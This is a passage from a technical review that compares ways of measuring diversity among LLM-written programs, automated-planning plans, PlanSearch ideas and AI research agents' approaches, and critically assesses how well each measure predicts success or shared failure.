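Among valid programs, however, the embedding metric moved in the same direction as behavioural diversity. Reinforcement learning lowered both by more than two standard deviations, while lexical and syntactic diversity hardly changed. Much of the apparent failure of embeddings therefore came from applying them to broken outputs. Word counts missed a large rise in duplicates even when every program worked. These results are averages for training methods, so they don't show that embeddings can be used to identify which two programs in a batch behave alike.

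Shypula and colleagues also tested 100 creative-writing prompts, which are closer to plans in form. Since nobody can run a story, GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each one and the similarity of each pair, on scales from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

In stories, preference tuning raised lexical diversity by 1.48, although it lowered it in code. The judge's rating of how much the stories differed fell by 2.39, but the score that also counts quality rose by 1.54. Preference-tuned models thus used more varied words to write stories with less varied content. The rise in the combined score depends on how the formula weighs quality against difference. Two stories of quality 0.9 that differ by 0.4 score 0.32, while two of quality 0.5 that differ by 0.8 score 0.20. A user who wants varied ideas and can fix poor writing might prefer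 the second pair. The researchers consider the judge's scores harder to interpret than whether a program runs.

### Different algorithms with the same output

Rival plans usually share a goal, but the open-ended tasks don't set one. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) studied programs written to solve the same stated problem. They kept only the solutions that passed the tests and counted the different algorithms among them.

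A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generates a description of what two solutions do and then classifies their logic as similar or not. The clustering procedure picks one solution at random, compares every other solution with it, and puts the similar ones in its cluster. It then repeats this with the remaining solutions. The procedure compares solutions only with the one that started each cluster, so a different random pick can produce different clusters.

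Two measures summarise the result. For N solutions in clusters of sizes s₁ to s_M, the expected number of algorithms in a random sample of K solutions is

DA@K = Σ [1 − C(N − sₘ, K) / C(N, K)], summed over the M clusters

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that the sample includes at least one solution from that cluster. The second measure, the effective number of algorithms (EA), is the Vendi Score with every pair of solutions counted as either identical or unrelated. If ten solutions form clusters of 8, 1 and 1, DA@5 is 2.0 and EA is 1.9, although there are three algorithms in total.

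On introductory problems from the competition site AtCoder, human solutions had an EA of 2.08, compared with 1.55 for DeepSeek Coder 33B and 1.22 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced fewer methods than DeepSeek even though it was more reliable, solving 94 per cent of the problems within ten attempts against DeepSeek's 88 per cent.

Raising the temperature of DeepSeek Coder from 0.2 to 1.4 generally increased the number of different algorithms among its correct solutions. The chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose up to a temperature of 1.0 and then fell. At 1.4, algorithmic diversity also dropped on problems from another site, CodeForces, probably because the model wrote too few correct programs.

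Pooling correct solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek Coder and GPT-4o raised EA to 1.92 on introductory CodeForces problems, 0.20 above the best single model. On AtCoder the gain was only 0.015, and the best pair of models scored slightly higher than all three together. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of models matters, but the contrast between the sites suggests that the problem matters too. Many introductory AtCoder problems have one obvious method, so adding another model cannot supply alternatives that hardly anyone would use.

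These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues asked graduate students whether they agreed with 60 of its verdicts. The students accepted 91 per cent for pairs with similar code but 72 per cent for the pairs that differed most in wording, where agreement among the students was also weak. Some people, for instance, count two standard ways of searching a network as one method, while others count them as two. The students were also approving or rejecting verdicts they had already seen, which is easier than reaching one unaided.

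One of the judge's mistakes was on a problem about counting three-digit passwords. One program calculated N × N × N, and another listed every password and counted the list. The judge called them similar because both count combinations. For N = 1,000, the second program would list a billion passwords and could run out of time or memory, while the first would answer immediately. Two programs can pass the same tests and still have different weaknesses.

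Newer work finds similar effects of temperature. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025), GPT-4o's working sorting programs used a wider range of operations as the temperature rose. *DivAlgo* (2026) uses a version of the Vendi Score to measure the diversity of algorithms in solutions from 24 models. In three models chosen for closer study, including Gemma 4 31B, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the score, and raising it to 1.2 added about 0.5 more. Weaker models also produced fewer correct solutions as the temperature rose.

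### From working programs to failing plans

Neither main study compares failures. A program counts towards effective semantic diversity only if it runs on every test, and Lee and colleagues clustered only solutions that passed. Every program that contributes to either score therefore has a failure vector of zeros, so disagreement and double-fault are both 0 for any two of them.

The failures appear only under new conditions. Suppose the four valid programs from the earlier example receive two more inputs, an empty list and a list with a word typed in place of a number.

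| Program | Empty list | List containing a word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Built-in sum | runs | crashes |
| 2. First number plus the others | crashes | crashes |
| 3. Largest number | crashes | crashes |
| 4. Count | runs | runs |

Programs 2 and 3 behaved differently on the original tests, but they fail on exactly the same inputs. Programs 1 and 2 behaved alike on those tests, but only one of them fails on the empty list. Knowing which programs behaved alike on the original tests would not have helped anyone choose two that fail on different inputs.

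Plans have the same problem, and most cannot be run before someone commits to one. A reviewer can still apply a validity check, discarding incoherent or unworkable plans before measuring how much the rest differ, so that bad plans don't count as variety. The check has to leave out the scenarios that the reviewer will later use to compare failures, because removing every plan that fails in any of them would leave no failures to compare.

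## Distances between plans in automated planning

A computer can simulate the plans studied in automated planning before anyone commits to them, which is not possible with prose plans. In this branch of AI, a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of a classical plan. A set of facts describes the world. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can start, and effects, the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when carried out in order from the initial state. For example, driving a truck from the depot to a shop has the precondition that the truck is at the depot and the effect that it is at the shop.

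Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, wanted planners to return several different plans for one goal, partly in case one failed. A system that chains web services together, for example, needs a spare chain that is unlikely to be down at the same time as the first. The paper proposes comparing plans by their actions, the states they pass through, or how one action depends on another. Much the same group gave fuller formulas in *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011).

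### Actions, causal links and states

The simplest formula treats a plan as a set of actions and ignores their order:

action-set distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) ÷ (number of different actions in either plan)

A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. A dummy start action supplies the initial facts, and a dummy goal action needs the facts that must hold at the end. Causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links instead of actions.

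State-sequence distance compares the facts that hold after each step. The difference Δ between two states is again one minus the facts they share divided by the facts in either. If one plan passes through states s₁ to sₖ and a plan of equal or shorter length passes through t₁ to tₘ, then

state distance = (1/k) × [Σ Δ(sᵢ, tᵢ) for i = 1 to m, plus (k − m)]

Each step without a partner counts as a complete difference. In a second version, the shorter plan stays in its final state, and the formula compares the longer plan's remaining steps with that state.

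Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the distances with three plans for one problem. Plan 1 uses actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and plan 2 uses a₁, a₂ and a₄. They share two of the four distinct actions, so their action-set distance is 0.5. They share three of seven causal links, so their causal-link distance is 4/7, or about 0.57.

Plans 1 and 3 share no actions, so their action-set distance is 1. Their state distance is 13/18, or 0.72, by the first version and 0.5 by the second. These values are consistent with a three-step plan and a two-step plan whose paired states differ by 7/6 in total. The first version counts the unmatched third step as 1, which gives (7/6 + 1)/3 = 13/18. The second keeps the shorter plan in its final state, so the third step adds only 1/3 and the distance is 1/2. Two plans can therefore share no actions and still pass through fairly similar states.

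An example from Srivastava and colleagues separates the three distances more sharply. The goal has three parts. One plan achieves them with three independent actions carried out in parallel, and a second plan carries out the same actions in sequence. A third plan also works in sequence, but its second and third actions each need the result of the action before. Applying the formulas gives these distances:

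| Pair of plans | Action-set | Causal-link | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel, in sequence | 0 | 0 | 0.93 or 0.43 |
| Independent sequence, dependent sequence | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 |

The two plans in the last row pass through the same states if every action succeeds. If the first action fails, the plan with independent actions still achieves two parts of the goal, while the other achieves none. State distance doesn't measure this difference because it compares only the states in successful runs.

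Causal links come closest to describing how a plan can fail, because a plan fails when something removes a fact that a later step needs. In the office example, shutting down the old system early breaks a link in plan C but not in plan A, while a corrupt source breaks a link in both plans.

The choice of distance also depends on what each one requires. Comparing actions requires only the two plans' action lists. Comparing causal links requires the preconditions and effects of every action, and comparing states requires a simulator. However, comparing states also works for plans written in different forms, such as a fixed sequence and a plan with branches.

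Nguyen and colleagues tested how closely the distances agree by asking a planner for sets of delivery plans at least a given distance apart. When they enforced action-set distance, the plans were on average 1.26 times as far apart by state and 1.99 times by causal link. When they enforced state distance, the plans were only 0.49 times as far apart by actions. Plans with different actions thus usually differed in their states and causal links too, but the reverse held less reliably. Action-set distance was also the hardest to enforce. The planner succeeded for 237 combinations of set size and minimum distance, compared with 462 for state distance and 565 for causal-link distance. The study compared the distances only with one another.

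### Distance without a real alternative

In *Measuring Plan Diversity*, Goldman and Kuter (2015) criticised the earlier distances for having no theoretical basis and giving inconsistent results on the same plans. They proposed measuring how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other, and estimated this with a file compressor.

Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, gives concrete cases. A traveller has to get from location 0 to location 2 through one of four intermediate points, 1a to 1d. One plan goes through 1a. Another also goes through 1a but makes a pointless detour from there and back before continuing. The detour adds two actions to the original two, so the action-set distance is 2/4 = 0.5. (Bryce prints 2/6, but the two plans contain only four different actions.)

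In Bryce's second case, two plans follow the same route with different trucks. Since each action includes the truck's name, the plans have no actions in common and their distance is 1, the same as for plans that take different routes. Causal-link distance has the same fault, because links contain action names.

A planner that maximises distance will produce plans that score as different without differing in useful ways. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, point out that a planner maximising the raw number of differing actions can drive a truck back and forth forever. Their own planner padded its plans with unnecessary actions when they used this measure. Dividing by the total number of actions caps the distance, but padding can still increase it. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the difference between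 two plans sometimes came from one being much longer, so they tested a rule requiring each plan to contribute a minimum share of the difference.

Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, measured how often generated plans merely pad or reorder another plan. They ran their own version of Coman and Muñoz-Avila's distance-seeking search on problems about moving crates between depots. It produced 1,848 plans, but only 54 remained after they removed the padded and reordered ones. A random search kept 3,181 of its 4,517 plans, but its plans contained more unnecessary actions. The shortest plan that used only the same actions was on average 74 per cent as long as the original, compared with 93 per cent for the distance-seeking search.

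Removing plans that only reorder another plan's actions suits a user who wants different sets of actions, but it can discard differences that matter when something fails. For example, backing up a database before upgrading it uses the same two actions as backing it up afterwards, but only the first order protects the records if the upgrade goes wrong.

Bryce addresses this by comparing plans by their landmarks. A landmark is a fact, or a list of alternative facts, that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the road example, every traveller must pass through 1a, 1b, 1c or 1d. Landmark distance applies the usual formula to the alternatives that two plans use from each list, then averages the results. Two plans that differ only by the detour or the change of truck have a distance of 0, and two that use different intermediate points have a distance of 1. In Bryce's experiments,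 a high landmark distance implied a high action-set distance, but not the other way round.

Landmark distance depends on the program that finds the landmarks. In a third road network, travellers can reach 1a through either of two earlier points. The program did not list those points as alternatives, so plans that went through different points had a distance of 0.

### Comparing plans by behaviour

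*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing plans by when, and in what order, they achieve the parts of a goal. In its example, a planetary rover has to send back soil data (A), rock data (B) and an image (C). Two plans contain the same ten actions in different orders, so their action-set distance is 0. If each step that completes a part of the goal is written as that part's letter, and every other step as X, the plans become XXBXXXXAXC and XXXCBXXXXA. These strings differ in five of ten positions, so their distance is 0.5.

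The researchers then took two pairs of plans for a depot problem. The plans in the first pair differ only in which truck they use. The plans in the second use the same actions but complete the deliveries in a different order. The scores below are similarities, so 1 means identical.

| Similarity | Different truck | Different delivery order |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of subgoals | 1.00 | 0.67 |
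| States | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Actions | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Subgoal order and action sets rank the pairs in opposite ways. The researchers prefer subgoal order because they treat plans as identical if they do the same thing with different trucks, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

In later work by the same group, *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single number with a grid. The user chooses features of a plan and divides each into a few values. For the rover, the features are the order of the samples and the number of rovers used. Each cell of the grid is a behaviour, and the diversity of a set of plans is the number of cells they occupy, called the behaviour count.

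In a comparison of two sets of three rover plans, set A scored higher than set B on action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29), but A contained only two behaviours while B contained three. As with embedding dispersion, an average over pairs can hide near-duplicates. With a grid, the user can also see which feature separates two plans, which a single distance doesn't show.

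The planner finds a plan, works out its behaviour, forbids that behaviour and searches again. Earlier planners with a similar loop forbade only the plan itself and its reorderings, so the next plan could be another minor variation. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the method to planners that rely on a simulator, using a logic for statements about what happens over time. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) uses the same loop and evaluates it qualitatively.

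The table of decisions for the office plans is a grid of this kind. If its only feature were when to copy the records, all three plans would fall in the same cell. The behaviour count therefore relates to failure only if whoever chose the features anticipated what might go wrong.

### Tests against outcomes

Coman and Muñoz-Avila came closest to testing plan distance against results. They generated plans for Wargus, a strategy game in which a player commands armies, and ran them against the game's built-in opponent. One version of their planner measured distance as the number of actions that differed between two plans. The other set the distance to 1 if the plans attacked with different types of unit and 0 otherwise. A third planner, the baseline, made some of its choices at random.

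Each planner produced three sets of four plans for each of five game scenarios. The researchers ran every plan four times, averaged its score and counted the distinct scores in each set. The planner using unit-type distance averaged 3.2 distinct scores per set, out of a possible 4, compared with 2.3 for action distance and 1.1 for random choices.

The result supports using a distance built on knowledge of the task, but the test's design favoured that distance. The researchers chose unit type partly because the number of points lost depends on which units are lost, so plans that differed in unit type were likely to differ in score. Plans with different scores also don't necessarily fail in different ways, since two plans can both win by different margins.

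Kulkarni and colleagues used the action, causal-link and state distances to predict how people would rate a robot's plans. People gave high ratings to plans whose actions they expected. None of these studies exposed distant plans to the same disturbances, model errors or execution failures and recorded which ones still worked, so they do not directly support the claim that a distant plan is a safer backup, which was one of the original reasons for measuring distance.

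Such a test requires changing the model after planning, for example by disabling a truck, closing a road or altering an action's effect, and then running the original plans again. Without that change, every failure vector would be all zeros, because a planner returns only plans that succeed in its own model. The same was true of the programs that passed all their tests.

Bryce's road network shows why the results could be surprising. Suppose truck 1 goes through 1a in plan 1, truck 2 goes through 1a in plan 2, and truck 1 goes through 1b in plan 3. Four things can go wrong: either truck can break down, and the road through either 1a or 1b can close.

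| Pair | Action-set distance | Landmark distance | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1a closed |
| Plans 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | truck 1 breaks down |
| Plans 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | none |

Action-set distance is the same for all three pairs. Plans 1 and 2 are duplicates under landmark distance, although they share no more failures than plans 1 and 3. Bryce's model has no facts about the condition of the trucks, so it cannot represent a breakdown, and changing trucks appears to make no difference.

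The 2023 comparison by Abdelwahed and colleagues includes a similar case, in which one plan refuels a plane before the flights and another refuels it at the end. The researchers see little difference between the plans, but if the plane started with less fuel than the planner assumed, the second could fail while the first succeeded. Whether a difference between plans is superficial therefore depends on what might go wrong, which a distance computed from the model alone does not take into account.

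### From prose to actions and dependencies

To apply any of these distances to prose plans, a person or language model must first extract a list of standard actions from each plan. This requires dividing the text into actions, giving the same action the same name in every plan, and keeping details that change an action's effect.

Errors in extracting actions can change the distances between the office plans. With standard names, A and B each consist of "copy records" and "switch all users", so their action-set distance is 0. A and C share one of their three distinct actions, so their distance is 2/3. If the extractor keeps B's own words, "duplicate" and "move", the distance between A and B becomes 1. If it drops the number of users, the distance between A and C becomes 0. Either mistake reproduces the faults of the text metrics, even though the action-set distance looks more rigorous.

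Differences in detail can also distort the distance. Suppose a fourth plan expands A by adding "check the copy" and "email the staff". The two plans share two of their four distinct actions, so the distance is 0.5. The email may be padding, but the check could catch a corrupt source before anyone switches. Counting actions gives both the same weight. Conditional steps, such as "if logins fail, reopen the old system", do not fit a plain sequence, and an extractor that leaves them out may remove the plan's main protection.

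Dependencies are harder to extract because writers rarely state them. None of the three office plans mentions that the source must be intact. Bachor, Dekker and Behnke study a related task called domain learning, which infers the preconditions and effects of actions from sequences that someone has carried out. They show that one can infer that some features of the world exist without observing its states, if the plans contain no redundant actions. Proposers' plans have not been carried out and may well contain redundant actions.

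An extractor could supply missing dependencies from general knowledge, but it may also miss an assumption that every proposer overlooked. Leaving out a shared dependency makes plans look further apart. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, plans 1 and 2 share three of seven causal links. If an extractor missed two of the shared links, the plans would share one of five, and the distance would rise from 0.57 to 0.80. The error would be largest for plans that rely on the same unstated assumption, which are the plans most likely to fail together.

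A language model can score the similarity of two plans directly, without extracting their actions and links, but then a reviewer has no list to check. With an extractor, a reviewer can test for some extraction errors before trusting the distances. Two paraphrases of one plan should have a distance of 0, and changing "all" to "ten" should produce a distance greater than 0. Two people can also extract the dependencies separately and compare their lists, although they could agree and still both have missed an assumption.

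## Diversity of ideas as a predictor of search success

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) built a search method called PlanSearch in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. A model generates many plans in ordinary language for one programming problem and writes code from each, so each plan can be tested by running its code. The researchers also scored how varied the ideas in the resulting programs were and compared that score with the gain from searching.

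Wang and colleagues noticed that a model asked for the same program many times tends to change minor details and keep the same mistaken idea. Two experiments with GPT-4o-mini suggested that the idea matters more than the code. When they gave the model a description of a correct solution, even one of about ten tokens (words or parts of words), it solved significantly more problems. They also took 75 problems that the model solved only some of the time, and had it write five plans for each problem and 25 programs from each plan. Each plan's success rate tended towards either 0 or 100 per cent.

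Programs written from one bad plan therefore mostly fail together, even if their code differs. The experiment does not show whether programs from two different plans fail separately, since both plans can be wrong.

### From observations to programs

PlanSearch works in five steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes some observations about it, usually three to six.
2. The method forms every combination of at most two observations. Four observations give 11 combinations: six pairs, four single observations and one empty set.
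3. For each combination, the model derives new observations from the old ones, and the method combines these in the same way. If each of the 11 combinations leads to four new observations, there are now 11 × 11 = 121 combinations.
4. The model writes a plan from each combination. The researchers then tell it to suppose that the plan is wrong, and it criticises the plan and writes another. This doubles the number of plans to 242.
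5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode, an outline of the program, and then into Python.

Suppose the problem is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. One observation might be that each number has exactly one possible partner, which suggests storing the numbers already seen and looking up the partner of each new one. Another might be that a sorted list can be searched from both ends, which suggests a different program. Some observations will be false, but PlanSearch keeps them because their purpose is to steer the model away from its usual answer.

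### Results on models from 2024

The outcome measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all of a problem's tests. Wang and colleagues compared PlanSearch with repeated sampling, in which the model writes a program directly each time. LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems, and they used only those from May to September 2024 because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are easier, and the models already solved more than 70 per cent of their problems with one attempt.

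| Per cent solved | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 200 samples | LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch | HumanEval+, 200 samples | HumanEval+, PlanSearch | MBPP+, 200 samples | MBPP+, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 | 95.0 | 98.2 | 83.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 | 91.4 | 99.3 | 81.9 | 92.6 |
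| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 83.0 | 93.7 |

PlanSearch was also allowed 200 attempts. It scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by 12 to 21 percentage points on LiveCodeBench. IdeaSearch, a simpler method in which the model writes one plan and then one program from it, scored between the other two in eleven of the twelve.

These results are two years old, and newer models may not gain as much. Even in 2024, PlanSearch barely helped o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which solved 90.8 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with repeated sampling and 91.3 per cent with PlanSearch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark left little room for improvement and that adding one search method to another brings diminishing returns. PlanSearch also used about 1,430 tokens per program, against 240 for repeated sampling, so it was the better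 choice only with a budget of at least 10,000 tokens per problem.

For several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single PlanSearch program was less likely to be correct than a single program from repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues explain how a method can be worse on one attempt but better on many. Suppose one method has success rates of 0.1, 70 and 90 per cent on three problems, and another has 5, 10 and 25 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the first method solves 53 per cent of the problems on average and the second solves 13 per cent. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the success rate, and the averages rise to 67 per cent for the first method and 84 per cent for the second. Most of the first method's attempts are on problems it has already solved.

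### Scoring the ideas

To measure diversity, Wang and colleagues took up to 40 programs per problem and had a model summarise the idea behind each one in ordinary language. GPT-4o-mini then read the problem, two programs and their summaries, and answered yes or no to whether the ideas were the same. With 40 programs, that makes 780 pairs. The score for a problem is

D = 1 − (number of pairs with the same idea) ÷ (number of pairs)

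D is the share of program pairs that a judge found to have different ideas. The paper's prose describes D as the chance that two programs are similar, which is the opposite of what its formula computes. The researchers averaged D over all the problems in a benchmark. Shypula and colleagues used the same pairwise formula for valid programs, but they compared outputs instead of using a judge's verdicts.

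A pool of ten programs scores 0.56 if they split evenly between two ideas, and 0.20 if nine share one idea and the tenth has another. Counting ideas would give two for both pools, which is why Wang and colleagues preferred comparing pairs of programs.

But a search needs only one correct program, and D gives little weight to a rare idea. If 39 of 40 programs share a wrong idea and the last one is correct, the search succeeds even though D is only 39/780 = 0.05. If the 40 programs split evenly between two wrong ideas, the search fails even though D is 0.51. Lee and colleagues avoided the second case by counting algorithms only among correct solutions, whereas D covers incorrect programs too.

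### Fifteen points and a shared denominator

Wang and colleagues claim that idea diversity accurately predicts the gain from search for every model, method and benchmark they analysed. They plotted D against the relative improvement from pass@1 to pass@200 and found a strong positive relationship, but they give no correlation coefficient. If each combination of model and method is one point, there are about 15 points on LiveCodeBench (five models and three methods) and 12 on each of the other benchmarks. These points are not independent, because each model accounts for three of them. Wang and colleagues did not use D to forecast the gain for a model they had left out, so "predicts" here means that D fits results they already had.

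The outcome does not separate diversity from model strength, because relative improvement is

(pass@200 − pass@1) ÷ pass@1

With one attempt, o1-mini solved 69.5 per cent of the problems, so its relative improvement could not exceed 44 per cent, while GPT-4o's could have reached 142 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that o1-mini's ideas were not very diverse and took this as support for their claim, but its high starting score would have limited its improvement anyway.

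A more diverse method can also show a larger relative improvement without solving more problems. Suppose two methods both solve 60 per cent of problems within 200 attempts, but one solves 40 per cent with a single attempt and the other 30 per cent. Their relative improvements are 50 and 100 per cent respectively. A pool with more wrong ideas tends to have a higher D and a lower pass@1, which makes D and relative improvement rise together.

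The LiveCodeBench results address part of this objection. The other four models all solved between 39.0 and 41.4 per cent with one repeated-sampling attempt, so their starting accuracy cannot explain much of the difference in their gains from repeated sampling. PlanSearch also raised pass@200 itself for all four. It gave the models more reasoning steps as well as more varied ideas, but if the extra reasoning had just improved the average program, pass@1 would have risen too, and for several models it fell. The results are good evidence that spreading attempts over more ideas helped these models, but weaker evidence that D can rank models or methods by how much a search will help.

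The judge is another weak point, because Wang and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts with human ones. In Lee and colleagues' study, students disagreed with the judge most often on programs with very different wording, and GPT-4o-mini itself gave doubtful similarity scores when Shypula and colleagues tried it. If a judge labels a quarter of the pairs with identical ideas as different, a pool with only one idea scores 0.25. If this error rate were the same for every method, the scores would be closer together but their order would stay mostly the same. If the judge made this error more often on PlanSearch's programs, for example because their summaries were more elaborate, the error would create part of the trend.

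### Architectures chosen by research agents

An AI research agent is a language model with a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that lets it propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,000 runs of such agents, using six models. The agents were tested on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions originally held for people on the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

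At the start of a run, the agent proposes up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the type of machine-learning model that each idea called for, such as a convolutional neural network or a set of decision trees. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas that use architecture i. Five ideas with the same architecture have an entropy of 0, a split of 2, 2 and 1 gives 1.52, and five different architectures give 2.32. The measure works on a decision the plan commits to, so rewording a plan doesn't affect it. It also ignores every other decision, including how the agent prepares the data and checks the result.

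Agents with higher entropy won more medals, but the points formed two clusters. The stronger cluster contained o3 and two gpt-oss models, and the weaker one contained Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. Two clusters can produce a clear correlation even if diversity makes no difference within either, so the pattern might mean only that better models also propose more varied ideas.

The description suggests that the entropy pools architectures over all 75 tasks. If so, an agent that always used one architecture for images and another for tables would score as diverse, although it had only one idea per task. A second measure avoids this by counting architectures within a task's first five ideas. The stronger models averaged 3.5 and the weaker ones 2.8, and this count also correlated with performance.

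In a follow-up experiment, Audran-Reiss and colleagues held the model constant, running DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the tasks, ten times each, with two scaffolds. To encourage variety, the normal prompts included the agent's earlier ideas, instructed it to address different aspects of the solution each time, and specified one simple idea, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. The low-diversity prompts replaced the last two instructions with one to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones. The share of tasks on which the agent used at most two architectures rose from 40 to 70 per cent, and the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other.

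About half of that fall came from two tasks that involved converting written text, such as numbers and dates, into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 in the same way, but they also tried something else that worked. This is a clear case of shared failure, in which several plans depended on a decision that the agent could not carry out.

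The new prompts may have changed more than diversity. They no longer asked for a simple first idea, which could have served as a fallback when more ambitious ones failed. The researchers acknowledge that changing a prompt can have side effects, and suggest using separate models to propose ideas and implement them. The experiment also only lowered diversity, so it doesn't show that raising diversity above the normal level would help.

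Audran-Reiss and colleagues also tried changing the sampling temperature after removing the instructions about variety, but this had no effect on the medal rate. They suspect that temperature also changed other abilities, such as coding. Another possible reason is that temperature mostly changes the wording rather than the content, as Tevet and Berant found for text.

### Two FML-bench studies

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of eight research problems and reported that agents that explored broadly did better than agents that kept refining one direction. Unlike MLE-bench, FML-bench gives the agent working code to improve. The revised *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, February 2026) gives a fuller analysis and compares the agents The AI Scientist, AIDE and Claude Code.

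The revised version measures exploration diversity with embeddings. After each step, a network trained on code and its data flow, GraphCodeBERT, assigns a vector to the agent's code. The score is the average distance of these vectors from their mean. Zou and colleagues observed that, with the language model held fixed, agents with higher scores tended to do better. The evidence is two comparisons between The AI Scientist and AIDE:

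| Language model | The AI Scientist: diversity | AIDE: diversity | The AI Scientist: best results | AIDE: best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 18.4 | 4 | 2 |

Diversity differs noticeably only in the Gemini comparison. Changing the model within The AI Scientist reverses the pattern, since GPT-5 gave higher diversity but fewer best results. The researchers conclude that diversity is not decisive when the agent stays the same and the model changes.

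They also correlated diversity with performance on each task and found positive correlations on five of the eight, some statistically significant and others only suggestive. The strongest was 0.84, for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Each correlation rests on at most 15 runs and mixes different models and agents. The agents also had unequal chances to explore. The AI Scientist completed all of its 100 steps, AIDE 54 or 69 per cent depending on the model, and Claude Code only 7 per cent. An agent that stops early has less time to try different approaches and to find a good one.

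In a second *FML-bench* paper, Zou, Lam and colleagues (May 2026) removed many of these differences. They ran six agents on 18 tasks, three times each, for 324 runs. Every agent used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments, and the agents differed only in how they chose what to try next. The researchers measured improvement over the starting code on held-out test data, scaled it by the range of possible results, and counted any decline as 0.

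Four of the study's twelve process metrics concern exploration. The table gives their Spearman correlations with improvement. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that far from zero if there were no relationship.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Average distance of the code versions from their mean | +0.09 | 0.091 |
| Uniqueness | Number of clusters of similar versions, divided by valid steps | +0.01 | 0.823 |
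| Reach | Greatest distance from the starting code | +0.12 | 0.039 |
| Effective dimension | How many directions the versions spread in | −0.14 | 0.011 |

Spread uses the same formula as the earlier exploration diversity, but its correlation with search success was no longer significant. Uniqueness, the closest of the four measures to a count of different solutions, had almost no correlation with success. OpenEvolve had the highest uniqueness but finished fourth. Autoresearch, a simple agent that keeps a change only if it helps, had the lowest uniqueness and almost tied for first.

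Zou and colleagues conclude that moving far from the starting code in a few directions is better than visiting many kinds of solution, but the evidence is thin. Effective dimension accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in ranks, and reach accounts for about 1 per cent. A strict correction for testing twelve metrics would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the four meets that threshold. Two other metrics do, and both reflect how early an agent improved on the starting code.

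### How the designs could give different answers

The May study pooled all 18 tasks, which alone could hide a relationship between diversity and success. Agents improved by 0.79 to 0.97 on a task about removing information from a model, but by at most 0.014 on one about recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image, so a run's rank in the pool depends heavily on its task. In an extreme case, each of 18 tasks would have one run with low diversity and one with high, the more diverse run would always do better, and the tasks' results wouldn't overlap. Diversity would then predict the better run within every task, but the pooled correlation would be only 0.05. The real tasks' results do overlap, so pooling weakens the correlation less, but correlations within each task, like those in the February revision, would be a fairer test.

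The studies also defined diversity differently. Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared the architectures that agents planned to use, before any code existed. The FML-bench metrics compare whole codebases after each change. Replacing one architecture with another may take only a few lines of code, while adding several new files may change the codebase's embedding a lot with little change to the method.

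The value of diverse ideas also depends on where the search starts. On MLE-bench, an agent that cannot make its first ideas work may have nothing to submit unless it tries a different one. On FML-bench, a bad idea uses up one experiment and leaves the original code intact. The steps also build on one another, so an agent that makes 30 small changes to a promising solution may keep improving it, even though the changes look repetitive. In PlanSearch, by contrast, a second program based on the same wrong idea adds almost nothing.

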